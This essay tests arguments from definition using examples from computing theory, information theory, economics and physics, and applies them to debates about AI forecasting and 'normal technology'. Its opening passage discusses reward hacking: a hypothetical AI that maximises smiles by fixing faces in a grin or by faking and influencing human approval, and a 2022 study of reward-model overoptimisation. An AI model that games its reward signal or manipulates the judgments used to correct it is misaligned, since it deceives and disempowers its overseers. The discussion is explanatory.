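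Hibbard's objection looks stronger now than it did in 2008. Current language models can explain that a microscopic drawing of a smile is not a happy person, so they have learned much more of what people mean than Yudkowsky's small data sets would suggest. But a system may know what people mean by happiness while its training rewards something else, so developers still have to make the system act on what it knows.

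Yudkowsky also argued that Hibbard's plan would fail even if the machine could identify human smiles perfectly. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it could produce more smiles by fixing people's faces in a permanent grin, whether or not they were pleased.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a milder version of this at OpenAI in 2022. A large model stood in for human judges, and they trained smaller models to predict its ratings of a chatbot's answers. Then they optimised the answers to score well with the smaller models. At first both the predicted ratings and the large model's ratings rose, but with further optimisation the predicted ratings kept rising while the large model's fell. The smaller models had learned from ordinary answers, and optimisation had produced answers unlike those. Using larger models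 and more data to predict the ratings delayed the decline.

Hibbard revised his proposal in 2004 so that expressions of human agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would then produce things that resembled people agreeing. His objection is too pessimistic for a machine that people can still correct, since every new judgment gives it an example from its current situation. The objection is more serious once the machine can influence those judgments.

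## How to test an argument from definition before relying on it

Some arguments from definition have held for machines that nobody had imagined when the arguments were made. Before anyone had built an electronic computer, Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Engineers have not found a way around this proof since.

A common modern version of the proof begins by supposing that somebody has written a perfect checker. We can then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if the checker predicts stopping and stopping otherwise. When D is given its own text, either prediction about D is wrong, so there can be no perfect checker.

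The proof relies only on the machine following exact instructions and never running out of memory, so it applies whether the machine uses gears, valves or silicon. It also applies to quantum computers, because an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can compute anything they can.

Strictly, no real computer meets the condition about memory, because its memory is finite. A computer with 1 kilobyte has 2^8,192 possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that without outside input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. In principle, a checker could wait to see whether it stops or starts repeating. That wait would be too long to be practical, but because the check is possible in principle, any argument for practical limits on checking real computers must also address time.

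In 1948, Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, proved a limit on how fast anyone can send information over a noisy channel while keeping errors as rare as they like. If the channel is B hertz wide and has steady random noise, and the signal has S/N times the power of the noise, the limit in bits per second is

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

A telephone call uses a band about 3,100 hertz wide. If the signal is 3,000 times as strong as the noise, Shannon's limit is about 36,000 bits a second. His proof covers every possible code, including those nobody had invented yet. By the mid-1990s modems had reached 33,600 bits a second, close to the limit.

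Broadband then carried millions of bits a second over the same copper wires. This was consistent with Shannon's theorem, because the telephone network filtered calls down to 3,100 hertz, while broadband equipment bypassed the filter and used a band of about a million hertz. Someone who argued "this is a telephone line, so it can't carry more than 36,000 bits a second" had the right theorem but mistook the 3,100-hertz limit, a typical feature of telephone lines, for part of their definition.

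Accounting identities hold for new inventions too. Economists define a country's output as consumption plus investment plus government purchases plus exports, minus imports. When a firm imports a $1 million server, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so output stays the same, as it would for an imported steam engine. The formula subtracts imports only because the other terms already include them, so the subtraction doesn't show, as some people conclude, that a country can raise its output simply by importing less. If the firm buys a server made at home instead, output may rise, but if it buys no server, output stays the same. We can't tell from the identity which of these the firm will do.

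All three arguments held because their conclusions follow only from the conditions in the definition, and people can check whether a new thing meets those conditions. For example, an engineer can measure a channel's bandwidth and noise level. The theorems that people misapplied to language models were also sound, but nobody had shown that the models met the theorems' conditions.

### Why perpetual motion is a different case

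In 1775, the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for squaring the circle or for perpetual motion machines. Squaring the circle means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass. In 1882, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible. A new drawing instrument wouldn't help, because using one would break the rules of the problem.

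Physicists reject machines that would do useful work forever without fuel because energy conservation has passed every test so far, not because the meaning of "machine" rules them out. They can also imagine observations that would count against the law. In 1903, Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde reported that radium gave off enough heat to melt more than its own weight of ice every hour, with no apparent source. Some physicists wondered whether the law had failed. They eventually traced the energy to the radium atoms, so the law held, but nobody could have found that out by defining "energy".

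An inventor gives a poor reply by saying that the law of conservation of energy was formed from older machines and that this one is new, if the machine consists of magnets, weights and wheels. Physicists have tested the law on those parts and on the forces between them. Only the arrangement is new, and that would not let the machine create energy.

### A procedure

Most arguments about new technologies rest on neither a theorem nor a law of physics. We can test them in five steps:

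1. Restate the argument without the disputed word.
2. Find the deciding property, which makes the conclusion true whatever people call the thing.
3. Ask what mechanism gave earlier members of the category that property.
4. Check whether the new thing has that mechanism, or another with the same effect.
5. Say what observation would count against the conclusion.

Suppose someone argues that a burning electric car is a fire, so firefighters can put it out by keeping air away from it. Restated without the word "fire", the claim is that the car will stop producing heat if air can't reach it. This depends on whether the reactions producing the heat need air. Burning wood needs air because the wood combines with oxygen from outside. In an overheated lithium-ion battery, chemicals inside the cells react with each other, and some release oxygen. Covering the car may hold back the flames, but the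 battery can keep heating and catch fire again hours later. If covered batteries regularly went cold and stayed cold, that would be evidence that covering the car is enough.

"It's a fire, so don't touch it" passes the same test, since a burning battery is hot enough to hurt someone. We have to repeat the test for each conclusion, because the same word can support one conclusion and not another.

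In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests forbidding the disputed word and asking whether the two sides can still state a disagreement that is part of the same dispute. If they can't, they were only disagreeing about the word. Willison and Karpathy's disagreement over whether 2025 was the year of agents was of this kind, because both expected the same systems to exist. If the two sides can, they have found a question that evidence might settle. Judge Boasberg did something similar in the Meta case when he asked where users would go rather than what kind of app they were using.

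Chalmers thinks that restating an argument without the disputed word may fail for a few basic concepts, perhaps including moral obligation, because people may have no simpler words for them. "Copy" and "tool" should be easier to replace. He also accepts that disputes about words can matter when people act on them, as courts do. A judge who has to apply the word "copy" can't stop using it.

People may then want a better definition. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a loose concept with a more exact one "explication", and in 1950 he listed four requirements for the new concept. It should be exact, simple, similar enough to the old concept to replace it, and fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general truths. Zoologists gave up a sense of "fish" that included whales because they could say much more about the narrower group. Carnap thought it made no sense to ask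 whether an explication was true, only whether it was satisfactory. A new definition of "agent" might therefore be useful for sorting AI systems, but researchers would still have to find out what the systems in each group do.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on untested theories

Asking for a mechanism is a hard test to apply, because several mechanisms may fit the same past. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008, while debating on a blog whether an AI system might improve itself so fast that it left everyone else far behind within weeks or even hours. Their posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

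Hanson used the example of a hammer. To work out whether it is safe to hold up in a thunderstorm, we need to know its length and whether it conducts electricity, but to work out the cost of carrying it, we need its volume and mass. Each list is an abstraction, which ignores some details to emphasise others, and no abstraction is best for every purpose. Hanson thought economists' abstractions for growth and innovation were suited to analysing the arrival of machine intelligence, because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades.

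In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky asked how anyone knows which details to keep in an abstraction. A pin ten feet long has little volume or mass but is very annoying to carry. We notice this by picturing someone trying to fit the pin into a toolbox, not by checking a list of the properties that mattered for hammers. Yudkowsky thought Hanson had assumed most of his conclusion when he grouped self-improving AI with farming and industry.

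Hanson replied that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should first test them where they know a lot. Yudkowsky answered that past data may fit several theories that differ only about the new case. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip. The doubling might depend on the passing of time, on rising investment, or on how much thinking researchers do.

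Suppose, for illustration, that computing power doubles every 18 months and that programs as good as human researchers take over the research, always running on the newest chips. If the doubling depends only on time, computing power will be four times as high after three years. But if it depends on the amount of thinking, the second doubling takes only 9 months, because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the third takes four and a half:

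18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

On this reading, any number of doublings would fit into three years until something else, such as the time it takes to build a factory, limited the pace. We can't tell from the historical record which reading is right, because human researchers' brains never got faster.

Hanson had used a standard growth model to study an economy with computer workers. Yudkowsky pointed out that the analysis did not cover workers who think faster than people, and asked how many assumptions someone could add to a tested model before it became an untested one. Hanson answered that the model's single figure for labour was meant to include speed. Yudkowsky replied that nine women can't have a baby in a month, so having a hundred times as many researchers isn't like having ones who work a hundred times as fast. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat speed separately.

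Yudkowsky also asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction. So Hanson's rule is a way to avoid bad theories, but it doesn't guarantee that a good one is available.

### Whose predictions did better

A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, compared the two men's side predictions with what had happened by about 15 years after the debate began.

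| Question | Yudkowsky in the debate | Hanson in the debate | Better, according to the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Probably | Probably not, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI systems be able to share what they have learned? | Only with difficulty | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
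| Will an improvement in one AI project help others much? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

The reviewer thought Hanson did a little better overall and that his preference for tested abstractions held up well. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. He based his views on computing power partly on how human brains had evolved. Someone who shared those views would have been very surprised by the next decade, when researchers made much of their progress by using far more computing power.

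The record is too small to settle which method is better, and readers disputed some of the scores. One objected that language models still can't learn from each other by exchanging their internal representations. Another gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting AI sooner and expecting it to be very general. The reviewer searched the debate for a clear prediction that simple designs would generalise widely and found none. The scores did not cover the main question, whether one system could race ahead of everyone else.

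Yudkowsky and Hanson each predicted well where they had found a mechanism that was really at work. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc because he looked at the system itself. He suggested replacing all its English words with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. Very little in Cyc connected the word "engineer" with actual engineers, so he expected it to contain almost no knowledge of the world. Hanson was right about shared designs because he relied on a pattern in many earlier technologies, whose makers tried various designs and then copied whatever worked. AI developers could copy each other too, so the pattern continued.

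### AI as a normal technology

A common but weak argument from definition is that because AI is a technology, it will spread as earlier ones did and people will manage it as they managed those. Hairpins, vaccines and nerve gas are all technologies, but they spread at different speeds and need very different management. "AI" is also a broad term. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people use the term for protein prediction, chess programs, translation and face matching, and argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies.

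The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a much better case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). By "normal" they mean that people shouldn't think of AI as something like a separate species. They expect its largest economic effects to take decades, but they don't consider it unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, because "normal" had misled some readers. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects to the word's rhetorical effect.

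Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on how long organisations take to change the way they work, so they could make it without the word "technology". They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt those products, and each step has its own speed limits. A company can release a better model overnight, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. American factories had electric motors by the 1890s but made their largest productivity gains from them in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned the buildings around many small motors instead of one large engine.

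Whether people will manage AI's dangers depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs but argued that AI's risks were abnormal, because even developers don't know what a new model will be able to do. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI.

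Kapoor and Narayanan find some reassurance in software that searches automatically for security flaws. Such tools have long been able to search on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them, but defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. That advantage still helps a company that makes web browsers and can quickly repair what it finds, but it is much weaker for a small hospital with nobody to install the repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk and need help, so even on their account, people can't expect AI to be managed well just because it is a technology.

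A critic of the economic forecast could ask whether AI might remove the delay. Factory owners took decades to adopt electricity partly because people had to work out new layouts and train others to use them. If AI systems could do much of that planning and training, companies might adopt AI faster. New companies might also start with AI and have nothing to reorganise. But laws, customers' habits and the need to build physical equipment would still slow adoption, and we can't tell from the history of electricity how long the remaining delay would be.

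theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will be able to do everything a person can do, but better. If it will, theahura thinks it is "almost tautological" that no jobs will remain. That moves too quickly from ability to employment. Customers may still want a person for some work, and the conclusion gives no date, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the next twenty years even if theahura is right about what AI will eventually be able to do.

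### What the forecasts have shown so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that most people had underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. He had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, which AI agents had found.

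The overall pattern depends on whose forecasts we count. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that its survey's median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast for a test of computer-security tasks was 20 points too low.

Most forecasters, including Todd, had expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between invention and adoption very well. But it does little to decide between their forecast of decades and Todd's view that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, because both sides predicted it.

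Some measures of adoption also rose faster than expected. Todd reports that most forecasters thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, sees people adopting generative AI in a thoroughly ordinary way. Both can be right, since a product can sell quickly while most of its users fit it into jobs they already had.

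If companies in heavily regulated industries reorganised around AI within two or three years and their output per worker jumped, that would be evidence against the claim that AI will spread slowly. If AI had been able to do most office work for a decade and offices had hardly changed, that would be strong evidence for it. Sales figures and test scores are less useful because either side can explain them.

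### Saying that this time is different

Someone who rejects an argument from past cases can make the opposite mistake, special pleading, which means exempting one case from a general rule without showing a relevant difference. Hanson compared forecasts of explosive AI growth with the business plans of internet start-ups, which often predicted a slow start and then enormous sales. He imagined a company whose many models of demand predict either very slow or very fast growth. The company argues that even a 0.1% chance of fast growth justifies spending a million dollars, since the profits would be in the billions. Hanson objected that hardly any million-dollar investments have ever earned billions, however many models predict it. Yudkowsky pointed out that Microsoft and Google had still done very well. But investors would have needed to know what set those companies apart from the thousands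 that made similar forecasts.

Yudkowsky's prediction about AI projects is a documented case of a failed exemption. In December 2008, he argued that improvements would mostly stay inside the project that made them, because AI researchers used such different designs that one group could make little use of another's work. He gave a reason for the exemption, so it was not the crudest kind of special pleading, and he was right that designs varied widely at the time. But Hanson replied that almost every new technology starts with a confusing variety of designs and later settles on a few. Early cars and computers had the same variety, so it did not set AI apart.

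By the time of the review, most leading systems used the same basic design, the transformer, and an improvement to it could help with speech, images and text. Kapoor and Narayanan put publicly available models at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. Yudkowsky could have tested his exemption in 2008 by asking whether other technologies had also started out with incompatible designs, and what had happened to them.

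It would be just as careless to conclude that no time is ever different. Hanson himself counted three jumps in the growth rate of the world's population or economy, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Someone extrapolating from the previous thousand years would have been wrong each time.
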